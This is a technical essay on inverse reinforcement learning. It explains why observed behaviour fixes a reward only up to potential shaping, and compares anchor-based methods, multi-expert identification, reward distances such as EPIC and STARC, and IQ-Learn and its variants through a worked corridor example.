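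Behavioural cloning therefore solves the IRL problem in a sense, since the logarithm of a cloned policy is a reward that explains the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses this reward as a starting point and then shapes it to meet whatever further conditions the analyst imposes. The corridor shows why one might want further conditions. For the soft agent, the two rewards are:

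| Action | Original reward | Advantage as reward |
|---|---|---|
| go in A | 0 | −1.22 |
| stay in A | 0 | −0.35 |
| go in B | 1 | −1.51 |
| stay in B | 0 | −0.25 |

The only action that earned a reward in the original corridor now has the lowest reward of the four, but both columns of rewards lead to the same choices.

Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods make a choice of this kind. These methods model the probability of a trajectory as proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its summed rewards. This amounts to giving every state the same value, as if the demonstrator cared only about the present step.

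### What each kind of access determines

An observer may have more information than a policy provides, or less. Skalse and colleagues compare sources of information by asking which changes to the reward would leave each source the same. Anything computed from a Q-function leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the Q-function itself. Advantages are computed from the Q-function, and a softmax policy is computed from the advantages. A greedy agent's actions show only which advantage is largest.

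| What the observer has | What it determines | Rewards that fit in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function, with P, γ and the bootstrap rule | r(s,a) exactly | One |
| Advantages, or a softmax policy at a known temperature | r(s,a) up to shaping | One for each choice of Φ(A) and Φ(B) |
| The actions of a greedy agent | Which actions are best | Any reward under which going is at least as good as staying |

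The first row describes a critic trained on a real reward signal. A Q-function inferred from behaviour belongs in the second row, even though it looks just as complete. Behaviour does not determine V(s), so its value depends on the fitting method, and the inversion converts that value into a specific reward.

If the reward depends on the next state, even a true Q-function determines only the reward's average over next states for each state and action, as with the coin-toss action in the previous section. The rewards for individual next states can change as long as this average stays the same, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. This also means that transitions that never happen can have any reward. For example, the reward for choosing to stay in A but landing in T could be a million without affecting any Q-value. This matters only if the dynamics change and the transition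 becomes possible.

A softmax policy also contains information about the scale of the rewards. If we double every reward in the corridor, the soft agent goes in B about 28% of the time instead of 22%. But an observer needs to know the temperature to recover the scale, because doubling the temperature as well brings the figure back to 22%.

The observer also has to know which kind of softmax agent is acting. A Boltzmann-rational agent computes ordinary Q-values with the maximum rule, then samples actions from their softmax. Skalse and colleagues prove that its behaviour also determines the reward up to shaping. In the corridor, such an agent goes in B about 52% of the time. Suppose an observer knows that staying earns nothing, which makes staying an anchor action, but mistakes this agent for one that values entropy. The observer would infer a reward of 6.8 for going in B, when the true reward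 is 1.

A greedy agent's behaviour does not reveal even the sizes of the advantages. According to Skalse and colleagues, a reward remains possible if, for some value function, each best action exactly achieves the value of its state and every other action falls short of it. In the corridor, for example, the reward could be −4.5 for going in A, 5 for going in B, −100 for staying in A and 0.4 for staying in B. No potential connects this reward to the original, because its advantages are different. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the behaviour does not reveal the reward's scale.

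This does not contradict Ng, Harada and Russell, who also proved that any bonus outside the shaping family changes the optimal policy in some environment. Their result concerns bonuses that leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, but an observer with data from only one environment has to allow for every reward that fits that data.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any greedy agent, because it makes all actions equally good. Skalse and colleagues exclude this reward by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an action it never takes must be worse. This is a strong assumption, because a real agent may break ties by habit. It also still leaves many rewards that fit, such as the original reward divided by a million.

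### Does a shaped reward misdescribe the agent?

With the original reward, the corridor agent receives 1 for leaving through the exit. With the shaped reward, it receives 0.45 for reaching B, 0.5 for leaving B, and a small penalty for lingering. Does either reward better describe what the agent pursues?

The rewards in a shaping family are arguably equally accurate. Shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out, the difference in value between any two policies is then the same for every reward in the family, so anyone who only wants to compare policies in this environment can use whichever reward is convenient.

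Skalse and colleagues connect this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, in which preferences between gambles determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. When the theory is applied to whole trajectories, changing the unit corresponds to scaling the reward, and changing the zero point corresponds to shaping it with a potential that has the same value in every starting state. On this view, the choice between shaped rewards is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

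Even an agent's behaviour during training may not determine its reward. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives none but starts with Q-values based on the same potential. An agent that heads for B early in training might be receiving a shaping reward for getting there, or its initial Q-values might have been higher in B.

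The argument against treating these rewards as equally accurate is that people use rewards to separate ends from means. Shaping can move any amount of a state's value into the reward, so a chess program could appear to be rewarded for strong positions. In the shaped corridor, reaching B looks like an end in itself. Someone auditing a model for unwanted goals would take that seriously, although the behaviour gives no evidence for it. Cao and colleagues note that predicting behaviour in a changed environment can also require the specific reward, because rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another.

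A critic trained on a real reward signal was trained on one particular set of numbers, so a recovered reward that differs from that signal by shaping is wrong, even if it would train the same policy. When the only evidence is behaviour in one environment, I don't think an analyst can justifiably say that the agent is rewarded for reaching B.

Some claims about rewards do hold for the whole shaping family. Over n steps, shaping changes the discounted reward by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the two end states and the number of steps. Shaping therefore doesn't change the difference in discounted reward between two routes with the same start, end and length. In the corridor, an agent can get from A to B in two steps by staying and then going, or by going and then staying. Both routes have a discounted reward of 0 under the original rewards and 0.405 under the shaped rewards (0.9 × 0.45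 for the first route and 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 for the second).

Comparing a step spent in A with a step spent in B would distinguish the two rewards, because staying is equally good in both states under the original reward but 0.05 worse in B under the shaped reward. The agent never faces that choice, because it only chooses between actions in its current state. A person could be asked to make it, though, and Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons between short stretches of behaviour would determine the reward of every possible transition, provided that the person's errors follow a known softmax pattern.

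## Ways to select one reward from those that fit

Behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state, the potential Φ(s), so one further fact about each state is enough to single out a reward. Economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. Observing a second agent with the same reward can also provide the missing information. Some algorithms select a reward by default, without notifying the user. Inverse soft-Q learning uses a regulariser that penalises large rewards, and adversarial IRL assumes that the reward depends only on the state.

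### Anchor actions

An anchor action is an action whose reward the analyst claims to know in every state. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus-engine replacement, the anchor is to replace the engine, because, as Kang explains, the model takes the cost of a new engine as given. In other applications, the anchor is usually to do nothing, with a reward of zero.

Write a₀ for the anchor and suppose that its reward is zero. The calculation starts from a result that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993, which is that choice probabilities determine differences between Q-values. For a softmax agent,

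Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s).

Van der Laan and colleagues note that this relation lets economists estimate a model without solving the agent's decision problem again for each candidate reward.

The next step is to find V. The softmax formula gives V(s) = Q(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s). Since the anchor earns nothing, the Bellman equation says that Q(s,a₀) is just the discounted value of the next state. Together these give

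V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows the anchor.

This is the Bellman equation of an agent that always takes the anchor and earns −log π(a₀|s) at each step. It has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, and the unknown reward does not appear in it. Given V, the softmax formula gives the anchor's Q-value, the differences give all the others, and the inverse Bellman operator converts the Q-values into rewards. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the proof that this determines the reward.

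Only the equation for V depends on the bootstrap rule. With the maximum rule, V(s) exceeds Q(s,a₀) by the largest Q-difference, or by zero if the anchor a₀ is the best action, so this amount replaces −log π(a₀|s).

The Boltzmann-rational agent from the previous section, which uses the maximum rule, chooses go in the corridor 52.5% of the time in B and 52.2% in A. The logarithms of the odds give Q(s,go) − Q(s,stay) as 0.1 in B and 0.09 in A. If staying is worth 0, then

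V(B) = 0.1 + 0.9 × V(B), so V(B) = 1

V(A) = 0.09 + 0.9 × V(A), so V(A) = 0.9.

Going is the better action in both states, so its Q-values are also 1 in B and 0.9 in A. Its rewards are therefore 1 − 0 = 1 in B and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 in A, which are the true rewards.

Now suppose the analyst assumes that the reward for going is 0. Going from B ends the task, so Q(B,go) = 0 and V(B) = 0. Going from A leads to B, so Q(A,go) and V(A) are also 0. Staying is worse than going by 0.1 in B and by 0.09 in A. Because both states have a value of 0, the rewards for staying are −0.1 in B and −0.09 in A, which penalize the agent for each step of delay.

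So the same behaviour can be interpreted as seeking the exit or as disliking delay, depending on which action's reward the analyst set to zero. The analyst recovers the same two sets of rewards from the soft agent when using the soft value.

Setting an anchor's reward to zero is equivalent to shaping the true reward with a potential Φ(s) equal to the value, under the true reward, of always taking the anchor from s. Always staying earns nothing, so making it the anchor leaves the true rewards unchanged. Always going is worth 1 from B and 0.9 from A, and shaping with these values removes the reward for leaving. The recovered reward for an action is the value of taking that action once and the anchor from then on, minus the value of taking the anchor from the start.

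Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is true, but it also means that no record of behaviour from one environment can show that the anchor was wrong. A wrong anchor can still lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. In the rebuilt corridor of the first section, where *go* in A leads straight to T and *stay* leads to B, an agent that seeks the exit reward in B would choose *stay* in A, while one that dislikes delay would choose *go*.

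Small mistakes also grow. If the analyst assigns 0.01 to staying when it is really worth 0, V(B) becomes 0.11/(1 − 0.9) = 1.1, and the reward for leaving also becomes 1.1.

### Anchors with neural networks

Sinong Geng and colleagues built this calculation from neural networks in *Deep PQR* (2020), whose initials stand for policy, Q-function and reward. The policy can come from any method that imitates the agent well, since only its probabilities enter the calculation. A second network learns the anchor's Q-value from transitions in which the agent took the anchor. Its training target is the anchor's known reward plus

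γ[Q(s′,a₀) − log π(a₀|s′)],

where the bracket is V(s′) again. Training recomputes the targets with the latest network and repeats. If the agent rarely takes the anchor, this network has little to learn from.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, by Lars van der Laan, Nathan Kallus and Aurélien Bibaut, replaces the anchor with a more general condition. The analyst chooses a reference policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and requires the average reward under μ to equal g(s). An anchor is the special case in which μ always takes one action. The method, GenPQR, works as follows:

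1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as if it were the reward, and estimate the Q-function of the policy μ by repeated regression.
3. Subtract from each Q-value the average Q-value under μ in that state, then add g(s).

This works because log π(a|s) belongs to the right shaping family, and shaping does not change the advantages of a fixed policy. For the soft agent in B, log π is −0.251 for stay and −1.509 for go. With stay as the anchor, the Q-function of "always stay" is −0.251/(1 − 0.9) = −2.51 for staying and −1.51 for going. The difference of 1 is the reward for leaving.

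Setting the plain average of each state's rewards to zero is another common choice. For the corridor it gives a third reward function that fits the same behaviour:

| Action | Stay worth 0 | Go worth 0 | Average worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| go in A | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| stay in A | 0 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| go in B | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| stay in B | 0 | −0.1 | −0.09 |

The GenPQR experiments used DeepPQR's own simulated environment and gave both methods the same estimated policy. With 200 trajectories and the anchor action in 16% of transitions, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and an anchor share of 25%, the errors fell to 0.70 and 0.60. Raising the number of actions to 40 made the anchor rare again, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR probably did better because its regression learns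 from every transition, not only from those with the anchor.

Outcome data can sometimes replace an assumed anchor. Suppose a hospital has one record of doctors' decisions without outcomes, and another of patients' states and outcomes without the decisions. If the same doctors produced both, the average outcome in a state is the average reward under their policy, which supplies g(s) with μ = π. In a simulation with 20 actions and 5,000 trajectories of outcomes, using outcome data instead of an anchor reduced GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21. With only 100 trajectories, it made no clear difference.

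In all of these simulations the anchor's true reward was zero, so the results show how well each method estimates a reward when its assumption holds. An economist with real data has to justify the anchor on other grounds, such as knowing what an engine costs.

### A default inside Deep Inverse Q-learning

Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, claim to recover the true reward in closed form, without an anchor. They assume a Boltzmann-rational agent. For each action in a state, they write a linear equation that relates that action's reward to the average reward of the other actions. The known terms are the log-probabilities and the discounted values of the next states, which the algorithm has already computed if it works backwards from the terminal states.

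Adding the same number to all n rewards in a state keeps all these equations true. According to the paper's appendix, the equations have rank n − 1, while a unique solution requires rank n. The appendix also contains a proof that a solution always exists, which "a solver such as least-squares" can find.

The choice of solver therefore determines the constant. When a system has many solutions, standard least-squares routines return the one with the smallest sum of squares, which here is the one whose rewards sum to zero in each state. Such a routine would give the corridor the rewards in the last column of the table, with 0.09 for leaving B, where the true reward is 1, and a penalty for staying. The claim to recover the true reward would then hold only for tasks whose true rewards sum to zero in every state.

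A second version of the algorithm learns from sampled transitions without a solver. Each update moves one action's reward towards agreement with the other actions in its state, so the level at which the rewards settle depends on their starting values and the order of the updates.

The experiments score behaviour, so they do not test the claim. On Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid, Kalweit and colleagues measured how much true value an agent loses by following the learned reward's policy. The loss was 0.09 after less than two minutes of computation, compared with 11.58 after eight hours for maximum-entropy IRL, an older method. This is strong evidence that the method is fast and reproduces the policy, but any reward in the shaping family would score equally well.

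In a simulated driving task, agents that used the learned reward did better than an agent trained on the true reward for the same number of steps. Kalweit and colleagues attribute this to the long-term information in the learned reward. A shaped reward would contain that kind of information, so the result is, if anything, evidence against the claim that the method recovered the true reward.

### The same reward under two conditions

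A second agent with a different discount factor can serve the same purpose as an anchor. Suppose it is also Boltzmann-rational and has the same reward in the same corridor, but its discount factor is only 0.5. If the reward is 1 for leaving, a one-step delay in B halves its value, so the Q-difference is 0.5 and the agent goes 62% of the time. If the reward is instead −0.1 for staying, the Q-difference is 0.1 at any discount factor, and the agent goes 52% of the time. Its behaviour can therefore distinguish the two rewards, which both fit the more patient first agent's behaviour.

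Cao and colleagues generalize this for softmax agents. Each agent's policy gives the reward in terms of that agent's unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal removes the reward and leaves one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknown values for each state. They prove that the reward is unique up to an additive constant if the two situations are "value-distinguishing", which roughly means that the only shaping term available to both agents is a constant. In the corridor, even the constant is fixed, because the task can end.

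In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this condition into one that a computer can check. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix with two columns for each state. With n states, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1.

If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the condition becomes a requirement that actions in the environment lead to sufficiently different next states. Specifically, only constant functions of the state may have the same expected next value whichever action the agent takes.

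Rolland and colleagues tested both kinds of variation on a grid with 100 states, giving the agents different amounts of random movement in one test and different discount factors in the other. The rank condition held in both tests, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

It fails whenever part of the state, such as the weather, is exogenous, meaning that it evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. An agent that received an extra reward of 5 whenever it rained could not affect that bonus, so its choices would not reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that adding more agents never solves this problem. In their model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity varies by chance, the matrix had rank 552 when 799 was needed.

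Restricting the form of the reward can help identify it. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, capital stock and investment, two environments were enough to recover the weights exactly. Another option is to predict behaviour without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition under which every reward that fits the observed agents leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new environment. On a grid with wind, observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under other patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous.

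Passing the rank test is not always enough in practice, because a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can raise the rank of a matrix that should have failed. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to failing, to exceed a threshold. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5 times the error in the estimated transition matrices. Cao and colleagues add that the calculation magnifies errors in the estimated policies when the second-smallest singular value is small relative to the largest.

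The requirement that both agents have the same reward is harder to meet. Two drivers who differ in patience may well also want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single agent while its environment changes. This needs the weaker assumption that the agent keeps the same reward and adapts fully to each change.

A deadline can also provide the contrast, because one agent's behaviour can change as time runs out. Cao and colleagues show that this change can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward itself stays the same over time and the analyst knows what the agent receives at the end. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and different sequences of actions must lead it to divide its time among the states in sufficiently different ways. With one step left in B, an agent that wants the exit reward prefers going by a margin of 1, while an agent that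 dislikes delay prefers it by only 0.1.

### Comparing rewards while ignoring shaping

Researchers often test IRL methods on tasks whose true reward they know. Comparing the recovered and true rewards directly would penalise a method for missing the shaping potential. Several distances avoid this by first converting each reward to a canonical form that is the same for every reward in a shaping family.

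Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when both the action and the next state are random. EPIC's canonical form is, apart from a constant,

r(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s).

Shaping the reward also changes m, and the changes cancel. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation does not depend on scale or added constants, so doubling a reward does not affect the distance.

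EPIC needs no knowledge of the dynamics, but as a result its random next states include ones that could never follow s. A learned reward network was not trained on such transitions, so its output for them is arbitrary. For example, the previous section's reward of a million for staying in A but landing in T would dominate m(A).

EPIC can also give a nonzero distance between rewards that are equivalent in the environment. The exit reward and the delay costs, written as functions of state and action as in the table above, have an EPIC distance of about 0.11 if all actions and all four possible transitions are weighted equally. The distance is not zero because the delay costs equal a shaped version of the exit reward on every transition that can happen, but not on the impossible ones.

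DARD, which Blake Wulfe and colleagues introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), draws the next states from the dynamics instead. Most of the calculation then uses transitions that can happen, but DARD needs a model of the environment. One term still pairs a state that can follow s with a state that can follow s′, and the agent may be unable to move between them. For the transition that stays in A, this term includes a move from B back to A.

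STARC, a family of distances from a 2023 paper of that name by Joar Skalse and colleagues, also treats rewards as equal if they differ only in how they spread an action's average reward over its next states. One of its canonical forms is the advantage of each action under a fixed policy, computed with the true dynamics. If that policy chooses actions by coin toss, all three columns of the corridor table have the last column as their canonical form, and the distance between any two of them is zero. STARC rescales each canonical reward to a standard size before comparing them. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting distance gives upper and lower bounds on the most an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is the true one.

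That guarantee holds only for the dynamics used in the calculation. The distance between the exit reward and the delay costs is zero in the original corridor, but they lead to different behaviour in the rebuilt one. Computing the canonical form also requires evaluating a policy under each reward, which takes a lot of computation in a large task.

These distances are too loose a test for a critic trained on a real reward signal, because an r̂ that was wrong by a shaping term would still have a STARC distance of zero from that reward.

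## Inverse soft-Q learning

Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn) fits a single Q-function to an expert's demonstrations, then applies the inverse Bellman operator to get a reward. Garg and colleagues designed it in 2021 mainly to imitate the expert's behaviour, with the reward as a by-product. It works without an anchor action because a penalty on large rewards selects one reward from the shaping family.

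### From a contest to a single Q-function

IQ-Learn starts from maximum-entropy IRL, which is a contest between two optimisers. One looks for a reward function under which the expert does better than any other policy. The other looks for a policy that does as well as possible under that reward, counting entropy. Let E_expert and E_π be averages over the states and actions that the expert and a policy π visit, where a visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The problem is to maximise over r, and minimise over π,

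E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

where H(π) is the average entropy of π, and ψ(r) is a penalty, or regulariser, on the reward.

Solving this directly takes two nested loops, because every change to the reward requires training a new policy. Adversarial methods such as GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) save time by alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy. Garg and colleagues describe such training as unstable and sensitive to small implementation details, and replace it with a search over Q-functions alone.

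For a fixed policy, each reward has exactly one Q-function, so nothing is lost by writing r as Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]. Here V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. With this substitution, the policy's part of the objective, E_π[r] + H(π), becomes E_π[V(s) − γV(s′)]. Written out along an episode, that is

(1 − γ)[V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + γ²V(s₂) − …]

and everything cancels except (1 − γ)V(s₀). This had to happen, since V(s₀) is by definition the total reward and entropy that the policy expects from the initial state.

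The policy now affects the objective only through V. A higher V lowers the objective because it reduces the reward implied for the expert's actions and increases the amount subtracted at the initial states. The policy that minimises the objective is therefore the one with the highest V in every state, which is the softmax policy of Q. This policy doesn't have to be trained, and V becomes the soft value.

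With the penalty that Garg and colleagues use most, the problem is then to maximise

J(Q) = E_expert[r̂] − λE_expert[r̂²] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], where r̂ = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the χ² version of IQ-Learn, because it amounts to minimising the χ² divergence between the fitted policy's visit distribution and the expert's, with a bonus for entropy. The χ² divergence measures how far apart two distributions are.

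J is concave, so it has a single maximum. The soft value is a convex function of Q, which makes both −V(s₀) and r̂ concave, and an increasing concave function of r̂ is concave too. But r̂ − λr̂² stops increasing once r̂ passes 1/(2λ), so Garg and colleagues must also show that the best reward never exceeds that value. The result also assumes a table of Q-values. If a neural network represents Q, the objective is not concave in the network's weights, and training can end at a poor solution.

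### Training with and without the environment

The last term of J involves only initial states, and Garg and colleagues found that training on it directly overfits V at those states. The cancellation above works for transitions from any policy, so the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over such transitions can replace (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]. The online variant takes half of these transitions from the expert and half from the agent's own attempts, so it needs access to the environment. The offline variant uses only the expert's transitions.

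In the offline variant, the V(s′) terms outside the penalty cancel. What remains is

E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − λE_expert[r̂²].

For a softmax agent, Q(s,a) − V(s) equals log π(a|s), so the first term is the log-likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises. Offline IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning with a penalty on the implied reward, and the dynamics affect the objective only through the penalty.

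With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the soft value is an integral that is usually too hard to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a second network to approximate the softmax policy. It alternates between improving Q for the current policy and moving the policy towards the softmax of Q.

IQ-Learn has no model of the dynamics, so it evaluates r̂ using the single next state recorded for each transition in the data. In a stochastic environment, squaring this single-transition value adds λγ² times the variance of V(s′) to the penalty. Training therefore also discourages Q-functions for which V(s′) varies widely across the possible next states.

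IQ-Learn imitated experts very well. With one demonstration on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best of three rival methods. In offline tests, also with one demonstration, it matched the expert on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, and outperformed earlier methods, including the variational method AVRIL.

A small constructed task shows why IQ-Learn outperforms behavioural cloning. Half of all attempts reach a state that the single demonstration never visited, and one action leads from there back to states that it did visit. Behavioural cloning had no data on the unvisited state and scored about 54 out of 100. Online IQ-Learn scored 100 because an action that leads back to high-value states gets a high Q-value.

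None of these scores depends on which member of the shaping family IQ-Learn recovered.

### The reward that the penalty selects

Kang works out how J varies across the shaping family. The cancellation applies to the expert's own transitions, so with unlimited demonstrations, J without its penalty is E_expert[log π(a|s)] in the online variant too. Shaping leaves the policy unchanged, so this expectation is the same for every reward in the family, and any difference in J comes from the penalty. Kang calls the result a "penalty preference rather than statistical identification" of the true reward.

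In the corridor, if the soft agent starts every episode in A, V(T) is fixed at 0, and the penalty is so weak that the fitted policy matches the agent's exactly, then the penalty selects the potential that gives the smallest average squared reward. That potential is Φ(A) = 0.83 and Φ(B) = 0.94.

| Action | True reward | Reward that the penalty selects |
|---|---|---|
| go in A | 0 | 0.02 |
| stay in A | 0 | −0.08 |
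| go in B | 1 | 0.06 |
| stay in B | 0 | −0.09 |

The agent was rewarded for leaving, but IQ-Learn would recover rewards that mostly penalize waiting. This is because its squared penalty is larger for one reward of 1 than for many small negative rewards. The rewards it selects have an average square about 17 times smaller than that of the true rewards. The distortion should be worst in tasks with rare, large rewards, such as those for reaching a goal or winning a game.

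In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward is a case of shaping. The penalty therefore also sets the average recovered reward over the expert's data to zero, which minimizes the average squared reward. The method would recover the same reward for an expert who earned 5 at every step as for one who lost 5 at every step.

A stronger penalty changes the fitted policy as well. At the solution, the reward for each action is

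r̂(s,a) = (1 − ρ/ρ_E)/(2λ)

where ρ and ρ_E are the discounted frequencies with which the fitted policy and the expert take action a in state s. The reward is positive where the policy still does something less often than the expert, and negative where it does it more often. If the expert almost never takes an action, the reward for it can become hugely negative.

Different penalties give different rewards for the same action frequencies. If the fitted policy takes an action ten times as often as the expert, the χ² penalty, at the scale Garg and colleagues use, implies a reward of −18 for that action. Penalties based on the squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon divergences imply −0.68 and −0.60. Garg and colleagues tried all three penalties on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and the policies performed about equally well. I think this is good evidence that we can learn little about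 whether the reward is right from how well a policy imitates the expert.

The selected reward can fail when the environment changes. Garg and colleagues list as a limitation that "our recovered rewards depend on the environment dynamics", which they say prevents simple transfer to new settings. In the rebuilt corridor, where the agent reaches B by staying in A, the rewards in the table give going at once a value of 0.02 and staying a value of −0.08 + 0.9 × 0.06 ≈ −0.03. A reward-maximiser therefore leaves immediately and never reaches the true reward in B.

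Garg and colleagues also give a variant that learns rewards for states alone. It replaces the expert's actions in the objective with those of the current policy, so it can learn from demonstrations that record only states. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it scored 2,507 with one such demonstration and 3,465 with ten, close to the expert's 3,533. In a maze where an agent moves towards a target, the recovered reward was high on every side of the target, as expected of a reward that does not depend on the direction of movement.

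### The evidence for the recovered rewards

On Hopper, Garg and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between the recovered and the true rewards. In the appendix, they specify that these are rewards for whole episodes, in a test that used ten expert demonstrations, but not which policy produced the episodes. The policy matters because expert episodes on Hopper all earn nearly the same reward, while a mixture of good and bad episodes makes a high correlation much easier to get.

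The correlation was also 0.99 on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole, and 0.92 on LunarLander. It was 0.86 on Half-Cheetah, a running robot, and 0.67 on the video game Pong. On Hopper, GAIL reached 0.90, and SQIL, which trains its agent on an invented reward of 1 for the expert's transitions and 0 for the agent's own, reached 0.72.

Adding up rewards over an episode hides most of the effect of shaping. In the corridor, the discounted total for any complete episode from A is 0.83 lower under the selected reward than under the true one, because all the potentials except Φ(A) cancel. The true totals therefore have a correlation of 1 with the selected reward's totals, and with those of any other reward in the family, including one that gives zero reward for leaving. Across the four individual actions, weighted equally, the correlation between the two columns of the table is only 0.74.

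Without discounting, the potentials no longer cancel exactly, but episode length can then produce a high correlation by itself. Hopper gives a bonus for every step that the robot stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. Any recovered reward that is usually positive will therefore have larger totals in longer episodes. CartPole gives a reward of 1 at every step, so a correlation across single steps is undefined, and the 0.99 must come from longer episodes having higher recovered totals.

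A correlation also can't detect an added constant, such as the extra 0.2 per step that would keep the corridor agent in B forever.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* reports the stricter test, which compares recovered and true rewards on the same individual states and actions. IQ-Learn's average correlation over six maze and robot tasks was 0.53, ranging from 0.34 for a robot arm in a kitchen to 0.65 in a large maze. Garg and colleagues used different tasks, and the developers of a competing method ran this test and may not have tuned IQ-Learn as carefully as their own method. Still, 0.53 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well IQ-Learn recovers the reward for a single step.

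The remaining evidence is visual. Garg and colleagues trained IQ-Learn on 30 demonstrations in a grid world with five actions and mapped the rewards it recovered. In a second grid world, they judged its reward map very similar to one from classical maximum-entropy IRL, and IQ-Learn was more than three times as fast. This supports the claim that IQ-Learn solves the older method's problem in less time. But both methods face the same shaping ambiguity, so their rewards could match each other and still differ from the true reward.

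### Terminal states and the penalty

The corridor calculation fixed V(T) at 0. If the code lets the network determine V(T) instead, training can lower the penalty by setting all four rewards to zero and V(T) to 1.11. Going in B is still worth 0 + 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, every Q-value is correct, and the fitted policy matches the expert perfectly. However, the whole exit reward is now included in V(T), even though nothing happens in T.

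A new agent trained on this reward would receive only zeros. A soft agent would then choose "go" in B about 16% of the time instead of 22%, and an ordinary reward-maximiser would gain nothing by leaving.

*LS-IQ* (2023), by Firas Al-Hafez and colleagues, modifies IQ-Learn to handle terminal (absorbing) states. According to Kuchko's *DO-IQS* (2025), the method sets a fixed target for the reward and regresses towards it at the absorbing states. If the reward in T is R at every step, the value of T must be R/(1 − γ), so it can no longer include the exit reward.

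Targets of this kind follow naturally from a squared penalty. LS-IQ applies the penalty to the policy's transitions as well as the expert's. Completing the square then turns

E_expert[r̂] − E_π[r̂] − λE_expert[r̂²] − λE_π[r̂²]

into a constant minus

λE_expert[(r̂ − 1/(2λ))²] + λE_π[(r̂ + 1/(2λ))²].

The objective now pulls the reward towards 1/(2λ) on the expert's transitions and towards −1/(2λ) on the policy's. For given frequencies ρ_E and ρ, the optimal reward is (ρ_E − ρ)/(2λ(ρ_E + ρ)). This reward always lies between the two targets, whereas IQ-Learn's original reward has no lower bound.

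In this form, the reward is explicitly a score for resembling the expert. The designer chooses the targets, and changing the one for absorbing states would shift the recovered reward for reaching the exit. LS-IQ corrects how terminal states are handled and how large the rewards are, but it still relies on a penalty to choose between rewards that explain the same behaviour.

### Stopping problems

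In some tasks the only decision is when to stop, such as when to shut down a machine that may be about to fail. At each step the agent either continues and earns a continuation gain g(s), or ends the task and earns a stopping gain G(s). State B of the corridor is an example, where continuing earns 0 and stopping earns 1.

Kuchko's DO-IQS adapts IQ-Learn to such tasks. It treats the two gains as a single reward function with two actions, so the inverse Bellman operator recovers both. DO-IQS also learns a dynamics model from the recorded data, alternating between updates to the model and updates to the Q-function. Without access to the environment, it can then use the model to average over next states and correct the error from using only one observed next state.

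The main practical difficulty is that each recorded episode contains at most one decision to stop. A record of 100 machines, each observed for 1,000 steps, would have at most 100 stopping decisions among 100,000 observations, and few of them might lie near the far edge of the region where stopping is right. DO-IQS repeats the stopping examples more often in training. It can also add the continuation gain earned so far to the state. Kuchko reports that this improves performance when stopping decisions are sparse.

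Kuchko accepts that the recovered gains are not unique and instead judges the method by its stopping region, the set of states in which it would stop. The tests include a randomly drifting point in two dimensions and decisions about when to intervene before a critical event. Kuchko scores the decision in each state as correct or incorrect, using balanced accuracy, which gives stopping and continuing equal weight however rare stopping is.

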